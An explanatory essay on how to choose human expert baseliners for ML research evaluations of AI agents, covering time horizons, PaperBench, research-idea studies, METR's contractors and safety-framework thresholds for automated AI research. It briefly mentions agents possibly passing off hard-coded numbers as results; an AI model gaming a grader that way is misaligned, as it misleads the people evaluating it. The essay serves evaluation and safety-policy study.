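# Choosing who counts as an expert baseliner for ML research evaluations

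## What a human baseline is and whom it should stand for

A machine learning (ML) research evaluation is a test in which an AI agent (a language model that can write and run code on its own) attempts part of an AI researcher's work. The agent may have to make a small model train faster, write a kernel (a low-level program that runs one calculation quickly on one kind of chip), find the bug in a failing experiment, or rebuild a model from the paper that describes it. A program then scores the result. AI developers run these tests partly to learn how useful their models are and partly as a precaution, since a system that can do AI research could help build its successors faster.

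The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, are typical of current practice. In NanoGPT, the agent gets one graphics processor and a script that trains a small language model, and it has to reach a target quality in less training time. Its score is the share of the original training time it removes, so 0 means no improvement and 1 would mean training took no time. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has five hours to improve a raw open-source model's performance on a chosen benchmark. It scores 0 for matching the raw model and 1 for matching an instruction-tuned reference model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether Astra could reproduce biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without its usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance.

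A score on any of these tests means little without a human score to compare it with. Suppose an agent scores 0.5 on NanoGPT, which means it has halved the training time. A reader still can't tell whether that is impressive or an afternoon's work for a competent engineer. OpenAI reports that the best human solution so far scores 72.38%, which makes the script about 3.6 times as fast as the original, compared with twice as fast for the agent. The agent's score therefore looks respectable but clearly behind the best human's.

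Some reference points sound human but aren't. MLE-Bench Revised, another test in the same document, has 72 problems in the style of Kaggle, a platform that hosts ML competitions, and is scored as a percentile. OpenAI computes that percentile against solutions that it generated with an automated system using extra computing power, so a score at the 60th percentile doesn't mean that an agent outperformed 60% of the people on a Kaggle leaderboard.

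A *human baseline* is the human result on a task that evaluators compare with an AI system's result on the same task. A *baseliner* is a person who attempts an evaluation task so that the result can serve as a human baseline. Usually the baseliner gets the agent's instructions, a similar machine and a time limit, works on the problem, and submits a solution. The evaluators score it with the same program they use for the agent and record how long it took. Human baselines can also come from people who never thought of themselves as baseliners, as with the NanoGPT record and OpenAI's test of research debugging. The OpenAI test consists of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, and the human baseline is the hours or days that its experienced researchers originally spent fixing each one.

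### Human working time as a yardstick

Scores on different tasks don't share a unit, and this makes it hard to say anything general about an agent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, got round this by using human time as the unit. They work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Their 170 tasks run from single steps that take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, to software projects of up to 30 hours, and include seven ML research engineering problems of eight hours each. Baseliners attempted most of the tasks against the clock. Each AI agent attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers marked every run as a success or a failure. Then they fitted this curve for each agent:

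$$p_{\text{success}}(\text{agent}, \text{task}) = \sigma\big((\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}}) \cdot \beta_{\text{agent}}\big)$$

Here $t_{\text{task}}$ is the time the task takes people, computed as the geometric mean of the successful baseliners' times. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. For each agent, the fit produces $\beta_{\text{agent}}$, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h_{\text{agent}}$, the *time horizon*. When a task's human time equals $h_{\text{agent}}$, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So the time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

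Succeeding half the time is a low standard. An agent succeeds 80% of the time when σ(x) = 0.8, which gives x = ln 4, or about 1.39, and a task length of h·e^(−1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of around 24 minutes. The best system in their 2025 study, OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and current models are well beyond that.

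The formula uses the baseliners' times, so changing the baseliners changes an agent's horizon even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a different group had taken c times as long on every task. Each log t would rise by log c, the fitted log h would rise by the same amount, and the published horizon would be c times longer. As long as c is roughly equal across tasks, every agent's horizon would shift by the same factor, so the finding that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 would not change.

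The human baseliners' scores also set the pass mark. On the eight-hour research problems, an agent's run counted as a success if it reached the average score of the human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. Better baseliners would have raised that average, so fewer agent runs would have counted as successes.

The factor c can be large. On a small set of coding jobs from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. This makes sense, since the agents were also new to the code. If the same ratio held over the whole suite, which a handful of internal jobs can't establish, o3's 110 minutes of contractor time would equal 6 to 22 minutes of maintainer time, and both figures would be valid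 measurements of the same agent.

### Population, pool and sample

The word "experts" in a published comparison can refer to three groups. The *target population* is the group the claim is about. The *recruitment pool* is the group the evaluators could reach and invite. The *sample* is the people who did the tasks and had their results counted. For example, a headline may be about professional AI researchers when the recruitment pool was the mailing lists of two universities and the sample was eleven people.

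Whom a baseline stands for can matter a great deal, as a hypothetical example shows. An agent takes a NanoGPT-like test and cuts training time by 40%. Twelve people, four from each of three backgrounds, take the same test under the same conditions.

| Baseliners (invented) | Training time removed | Average | The agent's 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students in computer vision | 15, 22, 28, 35 | 25% | ahead of all four |
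| Contract software engineers | 25, 33, 38, 52 | 37% | ahead of three |
| Engineers who tune training code at a frontier laboratory | 41, 48, 55, 63 | 52% | behind all four |

The students, the contractors and the laboratory engineers could all fairly call themselves machine learning experts. An evaluator who recruited only the students would report that AI beats human experts by a wide margin. With only the contractors, the evaluator would report that AI matches human experts, and with only the laboratory engineers, that AI still trails them.

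Pooling everyone doesn't solve the problem. The average over all twelve is 38%, so the agent wins by two points, but this result depends on the decision to recruit four from each group. Suppose the evaluators invited all twelve, but three of the laboratory engineers were too busy, leaving only the one who scored 41. The average of the remaining nine falls to 32%, and the agent's lead grows to eight points. The sample changed, although the target population and the recruitment pool stayed the same and nobody did anything improper.

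### Working back from the claim

The right row of that table depends on what the evaluators want to claim. The first step in designing a human baseline is therefore to write that claim down and use it to define the target population, before considering who is available. Four kinds of claim are common in this field, and they require different groups of people.

If the claim is that the AI could replace a hire, the baseliners should represent the people who would otherwise get the job, meaning those who apply for such posts at that seniority and salary and are good enough to receive an offer. Recruiting more distinguished people doesn't make the test usefully stricter, since a professor's score doesn't show how a junior hire would perform. The claim should also specify how long the hire has been in the job. A new employee spends the first weeks learning the code, and the gap between METR's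 contractors and its maintainers suggests how much knowing the code can matter. An agent that matches a recruit on day one may be far from matching the same person a year later.

Job titles can suggest a human comparison that was never part of the claim. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had, by its own metrics, met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system able to do clearly specified research tasks while a person directs it. This definition specifies a type of work and a degree of supervision, but no human to compare the system with. OpenAI may well have met the goal on those terms. But "intern" makes readers think of a student on a summer placement, and supporting that comparison would require giving actual interns the same tasks.

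When the claim is that **the AI speeds up work at a frontier laboratory**, one of the companies that build the most capable models, the population is the researchers who already work there. The comparison is between how much they get done with the AI and without it. Whether the agent could beat any of them alone matters less, because an agent that loses to every one of them can still save each of them two hours a day. Winning on tidy eight-hour problems also doesn't guarantee that an agent will save much time, since the researchers may spend their time on something else.

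OpenAI reported publicly in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. This figure measures input. An agent-workday might replace a day of a researcher's time or ten minutes of it, and only a comparison with the researchers' own unassisted work could show which. Even a measured gain in productivity wouldn't show how much faster AI is progressing. Anthropic notes in its safety policy, discussed below, that doubling the input to research doesn't necessarily double the rate at which AI improves.

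**The AI has crossed a threshold in a safety framework.** In these frameworks, companies say at what level of capability they will take stronger precautions. The company has already specified the population for this claim, so evaluators don't choose it. They do need the current text, because companies have been changing the human roles in these documents.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. This definition refers to two groups of people. The first is mid-career research engineers, so neither second-year doctoral students nor world-record holders can stand in for them. The second is OpenAI's researchers as of 2024, who are hard to recruit because they have since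 built their habits around much stronger AI tools, and taking the tools away for a day doesn't quite restore how they worked then. The leading indicator for the higher level, Critical, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which changes the role from engineer to scientist and the standard from competent to better than human. A model can also reach Critical if a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, which is a criterion that involves no individual.

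Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting this document in August 2026, so the roles may change. The Astra system card, published two weeks later, still refers to the High level. Astra solved 78.05% of the problems on the debugging test, which OpenAI puts below its indicative threshold for High. The human reference for that test is "experienced OpenAI researchers" fixing faults in OpenAI's own experiments. These researchers are close to the population who would benefit, but they don't match the mid-career engineer in the definition.

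In March 2025, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research was the ability to fully automate "entry-level AI research work", according to the version log for its policy (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but added that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, no longer uses the entry-level researcher as the standard. The threshold is now met if models could fully substitute for "our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled its pace for reasons plausibly connected with automation.

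For someone planning a baseline, this is a bigger change than it looks. Evaluators can find an entry-level researcher, pay them and give them a task, but a whole research staff is an organisation that divides up work, argues about what to try next, and drops projects that aren't going anywhere. No number of individual baseliners on eight-hour tasks adds up to that. Individual comparisons still provide some evidence, because an agent that regularly loses to a single competent engineer on short, well-defined problems is unlikely to be able to replace the entire department, though winning is much weaker evidence that it can.

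Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to use information about "our own progress at accelerating ML R&D", alongside evaluations, to judge whether a model is at or near the framework's critical levels for ML research. The company reasons that an outsider might put more effort than the developer into drawing out a model's abilities in weapons or hacking, but that nobody is likely to put much more effort into ML research than Google DeepMind itself. The reference population is then the company's own staff, observed at work. This avoids nearly every recruitment problem, but outsiders can check little because the people, tasks and records are all inside the company.

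Whether such roles make good tripwires is disputed. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* objects that OpenAI's leading indicator for Critical comes too late, because it is met only when a model already does AI research better than the best humans. The essay proposes stopping instead when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months. The objection seems fair, but the proposed threshold also depends on who the baseliners are, though less visibly. If the baseline times had come from METR's maintainers rather than its contractors, and the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster on every task, all horizons would be shorter by that factor. At one doubling every seven months, the stop would then come about 16 to 29 months later. A rule like this therefore needs to specify the baseliners as well as the number.

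When the available people do not exactly match the written role, it helps to ask which mistake would be worse. Senior baseliners make a model look weaker, so using them makes it easier for a developer to show that its model is still below the level of an entry-level researcher. The cautious choice for that developer is to recruit at the stated level or, where there is doubt, slightly below it. If a company is claiming that its model has reached some human level, the cautious choice when in doubt is to recruit slightly above that level.

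To support the claim that **the AI exceeds the best humans**, a baseline must represent the extreme top of the field, which a random sample of experts is unlikely to include. Suppose "the best" means the top 1% of people who do a certain kind of work. Ten experts picked at random have a chance of 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%, of including at least one of them. With fifty experts the chance is about 40%, and it takes 230 to reach 90%. No evaluation with paid baseliners comes near that number for long tasks, so a good random sample, which the hiring claim needs, is close to useless here. Keeping only the best of several attempts as the human score (best of k) raises the baseline but doesn't make the baseliners top performers. Evaluators are better off using results that top performers have already produced, which they can find in competition rankings and public records. The 72.38% on NanoGPT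 is a reference of this sort. An agent that beats it has beaten the best solution anyone has produced so far, but not necessarily the best that people could produce if more of them tried.

### A measured person and an imagined one

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so evaluators may be tempted to describe the right person and estimate what that person would do. The two ways of arriving at a time horizon illustrate the difference between recruiting people and estimating their performance.

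METR timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, as they did the tasks. For 21 tasks, its researchers used their own estimates instead. Apart from those estimates, the baseline has the advantage of using measured times. But the professionals were the people METR could hire, and "a professional who agreed to do this and had never seen the code before" is not what people normally mean by an expert.

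WeirdML, a benchmark of deliberately unusual ML problems, has no human baseliners because its creator could not afford them. Instead, four language models estimated how long a "median AI researcher" would need to reach each of five score levels on 17 tasks. The prompt describes someone who knows the standard software libraries but is new to the particular problem, and who works alone with internet access and a modest graphics processor but no AI help. By these estimates, time horizons rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling roughly every five months.

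This specification is more explicit than many published baselines that used real people, but it doesn't define the group from which the median AI researcher is drawn. That group could be everyone who published at an ML conference last year, everyone with the job title, or the staff of the leading laboratories. The language models had to assume a group, and their estimates for the same task sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's creator made independent guesses for three of the tasks, which were a third of the models' estimates at the easiest score level and an eighth at the hardest. Rescaling all the estimates to match the human guesses reduces the 38 hours to between 5 and 13.

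The same correction changes the doubling time only a little, from 4.8 months to 5.7, as the formula predicts. An imagined reference person therefore works fairly well for tracking how fast systems improve, provided that the person stays the same from one model to the next. But a factor of three to eight greatly changes a claim about level, such as "this system does what takes a researcher a working week", so such a claim requires timing a real person on the work.

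### Who is there to ask

In practice, baseliners come from four pools, none of which exactly matches any of the populations described above. Doctoral students and academic researchers are numerous, used to open-ended problems, and easy to reach through departmental mailing lists, though many have never worked on a large training run. Industry engineers hired on contract write working code for a living and are paid by the hour, but they lack the background on each task that a colleague would have. Competition entrants and public record holders have already posted their scores, often after weeks of effort and under rules that the evaluators didn't set. Researchers from frontier AI laboratories are the group that safety thresholds mostly concern, but they are few, expensive, and often employed by the company whose model is being tested.

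## Doctoral students and academic researchers as baseliners

Reading a paper and rebuilding its experiments is ordinary work for doctoral students, so they are natural baseliners for a test of that work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used students this way at OpenAI, and other researchers still quote its human score.

### Replicating published papers

PaperBench consists of 20 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning selected for special presentation in 2024. An agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and has to write code from scratch that reproduces the results. It may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code. The evaluators then run the submission on a fresh machine, which makes it harder for an agent to pass off hard-coded numbers as results.

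A language model grades each submission against a rubric that OpenAI wrote with one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree of requirements. Each requirement at the bottom is graded pass or fail on whether a piece of code looks correct, an experiment ran, or a result matches the paper. The score for each higher requirement is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a paper has two main contributions, weighted 2 and 1, a submission that earns half the credit for the first and all the credit for the second scores (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/3, or 67%.

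For the human baseline, OpenAI recruited eight people who held or were pursuing an ML doctorate. They came from Berkeley, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, Cornell, Purdue, TU Wien and UMass Amherst. Each passed a CV screen and then a technical test on machine learning and git. The baseline covered four of the 20 papers, and participants worked on the ones they felt most confident of replicating. Each paper got three independent attempts, twelve in total, so some participants must have worked on more than one paper.

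The participants worked part-time over four weeks, but only the best of the three attempts on each paper continued after the first week. They had the same materials as the agents, nearly the same instructions, and in most cases the same modest GPU. Their timesheets also counted time when experiments ran unattended, for example overnight, so the "48 hours" in the published result includes more than active work.

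At that point the best human attempts averaged 41.4% on three of the papers. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, averaged 26.6% on the same papers. The comparison leaves out the fourth paper because the human attempt on it ended at 24 hours. The 41.4% is close to the best this group could do, because people worked on papers that suited them and only the strongest of three attempts counted. The agent had no choice of paper, and its score is an average over repeated runs.

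The result depended as much on the length of the test as on who took it. o1 led in the early hours but gained little after the first, and the humans overtook it after about a day. Starace and colleagues suggest that the humans started slowly because they were still digesting the paper. If OpenAI had paid the same eight people for only one working day each, o1 would have beaten their baseline.

The agent results above are now out of date. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, ran newer agents on all 20 papers in April 2026. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 averaged 29.45%, and their own system, AiScientist, reached 33.73%. The best average in OpenAI's main experiment a year earlier was 21.0%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

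The doctoral researchers may still have been ahead that spring, but comparing 33.73% with 41.4% can't establish this because the two scores come from different sets of papers and different grading models. The choice of papers can make a large difference. Codex, for example, scored 1.5% on one paper and 57% on another. The three papers were probably not unusual for o1, which averaged 26.0% in a 36-hour run over the full set, almost the same as on those three. Chen and colleagues compare the humans' 41% with an agent score of 21%, which is Claude's average over all 20 papers. That makes the gap 20 points, but it was 15 points on matching papers.

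Agents caught up sooner on the coding part of the work. A cheaper version of PaperBench grades only whether the code looks correct, without running it. On that version, *DeepCode* (2025) reports an average of 75.9% for its agent, against 72.4% for the best of three attempts by the doctoral researchers on the same papers. The agent's margin of error was 4.5 points, so the two are roughly tied. Coding is also the easier part of the work, and Starace and colleagues found that scores on this version correlate only weakly with scores on the full benchmark.

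The strongest current models have been tested on a different benchmark, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers papers from several scientific disciplines. GPT-6 Astra earned 59.08% of the available credit on its 93 tasks, but passed the 90% mark that counts as a full reproduction on only 13 of them. It would be surprising if a model that does this well still trailed the 2025 participants on the original three papers. But those participants never attempted the new tasks, so there is no human score to compare with the model's 59%.

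Repeating the 2025 baseline would not be straightforward either. OpenAI let its participants use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the 41.4% score reflects doctoral researchers working with the assistants of that time. Under the same rule today, a doctoral researcher could hand the whole paper to an agent and spend the month checking its output, and the score would then measure something different.

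### Writing ideas and carrying them out

Replication tests whether someone can follow a plan, but researchers also have to come up with one. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared academics' and a language model's ideas for research in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with text and speech.

Participants needed at least one paper at a major AI conference, which the researchers checked on Google Scholar. They recruited in the United States through NLP chat groups, social media and a conference. Of the 104 participants, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them, including 24 who did both. Each writer chose one of seven topics, had ten days to submit a proposal, and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. Writers promised not to use AI tools and spent an average of 5.5 hours on the task.

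The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it generated 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct, then ranked those and submitted the top ones. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that reviewers couldn't easily tell who had written them. On a ten-point scale, reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference.

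The human writers' own view of their submissions makes it hard to conclude from Si and colleagues' experiment that AI has better ideas than experts. When asked to rank the submitted idea among all the ideas they had ever worked on, the writers placed it, on average, in roughly the top 43%, slightly better than their median. Of the 49 writers, 37 had thought of the idea on the spot. The experiment therefore compared the best of a large batch of AI ideas with a fairly ordinary idea from each human. People's rankings of their own work may be unreliable, but a doctoral student has good reason to save a really good idea for their own paper rather than give it away for $300.

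Academics may hold back their best ideas from a baseline study because their careers depend on those ideas. A contract engineer writing a kernel for a client has no such reason to hold back. Anyone who uses academics as a baseline for creative work should at least ask them, as Si and colleagues did, how their submission compares with their usual work.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) removed part of the problem by having other people carry out the ideas. They recruited 66 researchers, checking profiles and interviewing candidates to find people who were qualified and committed, and 43 finished. Each participant named preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a human or the AI had written it. Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They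 could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the core method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the results, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

The AI ideas lost their advantage. These are the average scores, out of ten, for the ideas in the follow-up:

| | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, after execution | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, after execution |
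|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, but it is less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse. With one data point per idea, none of the final differences is statistically significant. The human lead becomes significant, on every measure except novelty, only if each of the 181 reviews is treated as independent, which is a generous assumption when several reviewers scored the same project. Much of the fall came from reviewers seeing actual results. Reviewers reading a proposal tend to assume that the method will work, but the finished paper can reveal that it barely beat a simple alternative or that the obvious comparison is missing.

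Both studies used a 2024 model, so their results are little guide to the ideas of current systems, but their lesson for human baselines is less dated. The human ideas looked clearly worse than the model's when judged as proposals, which each writer had spent a few hours on, but at least as good after someone else had spent a hundred hours carrying them out. An evaluator who wants to compare research ability but can collect only proposals may therefore rank humans and models in the wrong order.

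The people who carried out the ideas were not baseliners, but their backgrounds show how much published researchers can vary. Those who received human ideas had a median of 5 papers each, and those who received AI ideas had a median of 11. The AI-idea group also reported knowing its topics slightly better, while the human-idea group worked longer, 113 hours against 94. Random assignment balances such differences on average, but 43 people are too few to rely on it, and a baseline with eight people is much more exposed to them. The differences probably did little damage in this study, since reviewers gave both groups identical average scores for code quality and nearly identical ones for how faithfully they had followed the idea.

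### Authors as the reference for their own question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the work of academics who already had every reason to do their best. They took two unpublished papers that these academics had submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main ML conferences, and gave an agent the central question of each. The first paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and some of the academics who wrote it work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The second, led from the University of Toronto, was about detecting when the data that a model receives has changed. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate budget for graphics processors. Academics who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

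They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, and the authors said the first hypotheses resembled their own early ones. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then wrote long papers about negative results. A second run on the Toronto question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

It is hard to find a better human baseline than a team that has spent months on the exact question. Its members clearly know the subject and clearly tried. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent couldn't have found the answer online. The design also resembles a researcher delegating a whole project to an agent and then deciding whether the result is useful.

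The study covers only two papers, and it doesn't provide a human score. The authors graded the agent's papers, but no one graded the authors' papers on the same scale, so the study can't show how far behind the agent was. The authors also served as both the human reference and the judges. They knew that an AI had written the submissions, they had their own preferred approach to the question, and they co-authored the study. The scores were so low that bias probably didn't change the verdict, but it could easily decide a closer case.

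The humans also had far more time and computing power. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the reasoning, and both Claude agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. This argument is good for the two Claude runs but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea at scale.

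The verdict may not hold for newer systems. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that stronger models have replaced the ones in these tests, and that even the same model can do better inside a different system. Their example is ScientistTwo, a research pipeline from Google that uses Claude Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments. Nine human reviewers judged its papers to be on a par with accepted conference papers. However, its problems came with a program that scored each attempt, so it needed much less of the judgement that the agents in the other study lacked. Most of the evidence also comes from Google.

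### Whom academics can stand for

The strongest argument for recruiting academics is that an evaluator can check much of what they claim about themselves. Their publications are public and dated, and show what they have worked on and how much. Contract engineers often can't show their best work because it belongs to an employer. Academics are also used to vague problems and to reading papers closely, which suits them better to replication and open-ended research than to tasks like writing a fast kernel.

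Doctoral students and academic researchers are also affordable. Those who carried out research ideas for Si and colleagues earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing. That comes to about $2,660 for the average participant and $114,000 for all 43, before computing costs. Participants could also keep and publish their projects, and several did. An evaluator whose tasks must stay secret can't offer that, and would probably have to pay more.

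A publication list is limited evidence of skill, because ML papers usually have several authors and the list doesn't show who wrote the code. Presumably this is why OpenAI added a technical test to its CV screen. The list also doesn't show whether someone has run a large training job, which matters a great deal if the claim is about work at a frontier laboratory. The studies above mostly avoided this issue. PaperBench participants generally had one modest graphics processor, and Si and colleagues chose research on prompting (how to word instructions to a language model) because it needs very little hardware and they wanted projects that people with varied technical backgrounds could complete. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, however, the agents used hundreds of hours of processor time, and the teams used far more. Some academics clearly have run substantial experiments, so a recruiter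 has to ask each candidate about this experience.

The label itself is the other difficulty. "Enrolled in or completed a PhD" covers a student in the first month of a doctorate and a graduate with six years of research behind them. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues name the universities but don't say how many of the eight had graduated. The 49 idea writers in 2024 are better documented, and they varied enormously:

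- 36 were at doctoral level, most of them current students, nine were at master's level, and one was an undergraduate. The other three were a postdoctoral researcher, a research scientist and an engineer.
- They had between 2 and 52 papers each, with a median of 10.
- Their citations ranged from 2 to 4,553, with a median of 125 and an average of 477.

None of the writers or reviewers were professors. This is probably typical, since few professors have a hundred hours to spare for somebody else's experiment, so a baseline of "academic researchers" will usually be a baseline of students. Even a group that all met the same publication requirement can contain people at very different career stages, and the group's average may depend on how many people from each stage signed up.

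Doctoral students close to graduating are among those who apply for junior research posts, so they are a good baseline for the claim that an AI could do a new hire's job, or for a threshold defined by entry-level research. First-year students aren't yet applying for these posts, so an evaluator comparing an AI with new hires should leave them out or report them separately. Students can't stand in for the mid-career research engineers in OpenAI's framework. But if they are weaker at the task, an AI would match them sooner, so a company using them to decide whether to take precautions would err on the side of caution.

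## Industry engineers hired on contract

Most of the human completion times behind METR's time horizons come from engineers METR hired on contract. Kwa and colleagues drew them from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They averaged about five years' experience across the three fields, but the software engineers had more than the others, so the ML baseliners probably averaged less than five.

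### The same contractors, two kinds of test

The contractors worked on two of METR's three sets of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST is a collection of software, ML and cybersecurity tasks, of which Kwa and colleagues used 97, ranging from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench consists of seven eight-hour ML research problems. Together the two sets account for 558 human attempts.

On HCAST, contractors had to reach a target score as fast as they could, without AI tools. They earned a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other baseliners, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. On RE-Bench, they had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could and were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

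HCAST therefore yields a time and RE-Bench a pass mark, and a weak baseliner distorts both in the agent's favour.

METR's employees had also completed many of the tasks while checking that they were possible. Kwa and colleagues left these attempts out of the human baselines because many came from in-house staff or didn't follow the baseline procedure. This makes sense if the baseline is meant to represent a newcomer, since somebody who helped build a task isn't one. However, the researchers still used the length of those checking runs to help estimate times for tasks that no contractor had completed.

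METR did use employees for the third set, which has 66 tasks that take a few seconds each. Its normal setup added seconds or even tens of seconds to every measurement, which was too imprecise for timing a two-second answer, so staff used a special web app instead. These tasks need no background reading, and insiders presumably had little advantage.

Under this arrangement, the trend since 2019 combines completion times from two groups of people. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do almost nothing except the shortest tasks, so their horizons are based on employees' times, while those of recent models are based mostly on contractors' times. If contractors were much slower than employees would have been, the trend would exaggerate progress. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of this. Without the short tasks, the horizons of models from 2023 to 2025 doubled every 172 days, slightly faster than the 207 days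 for the whole period.

### Ninety minutes instead of eight hours

The method used to measure an agent's time horizon can also be applied to people. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours on a task, so Kwa and colleagues expected them to succeed half the time on tasks of about eight hours. The *human time horizon* they measured was about an hour and a half. If human and model time horizons were directly comparable, OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes, would already have been ahead of the contractors in early 2025.

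Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low, largely because of the pay scheme. A struggling contractor could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up, then moving on to another task. Some people also seem to have got bored or been interrupted, and others lacked the expertise the task required.

Someone recruiting baseliners would respond differently to each of these explanations. A better pay scheme could fix the incentives without changing the people. Insufficient expertise is a problem with who was hired or who got which task, and it occurred in a pool with good degrees and several years of experience. Without a count of how many failures each cause produced, it's impossible to say how much of the shortfall better pay would remove. The failures are also barely reflected in the published task lengths, because METR calculates those from successful attempts only.

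*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the contractors' success rates as the standard for AI agents. It defines an agent's horizon as the longest task on which the agent is at least as reliable as the human baseliners. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months over the same period on METR's usual 50% measure. AI would then reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

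Defining an agent's horizon as the task length at which its success rate equals that of people is appealing, because it doesn't hold the agent to a rate that people couldn't reach themselves. But the result depends heavily on how hard the contractors tried. Human and AI success rates both fall as tasks get longer, and if the two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either can enormously move the point where they cross. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a horizon of about 845,000 years for Claude Opus 4.5, which drops to 35.9 minutes if properly motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level moves much less, from early to late 2026, but the horizon is too unstable to support a claim about how capable a particular model is.

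### Contractors and maintainers on the same jobs

Contractors differ from a company's own staff in how well they know the code, as well as in expertise. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this familiarity using METR's own software. They took five recent issues (requests to fix a bug or make a change) from an internal code repository and split one of them in two. The maintainers (employees who look after that code) had resolved the issues as part of their ordinary work. Contractors and three AI models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, then tried some of the same tasks.

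Maintainers graded each solution as they would a colleague's. They gave it 1 if it could go into the codebase unchanged, 0.75 if it was acceptable apart from small quibbles, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Gap | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16× | 1 | 0.875 |
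| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5× | 0.25 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | – | – | – | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14× | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | – | – | – | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6× | 0.75 | 0 |

The figure of 5 to 18 times comes from this table. The lower end is probably an underestimate, because it comes from Issue 8, where the contractor's solution still wasn't ready to use after 113 minutes. Contractors took 14 to 19 times as long as the maintainers on the three jobs they completed to an acceptable standard.

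The jobs weren't intellectually demanding. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten Python files. Issue 8 was a one-sentence note that bootstrapping, a statistical procedure, did not reweight runs, which gave very little information to anyone who hadn't written the analysis. Contractors asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a tool for tracking data and rerunning analyses) and "what is bootstrapping again?"

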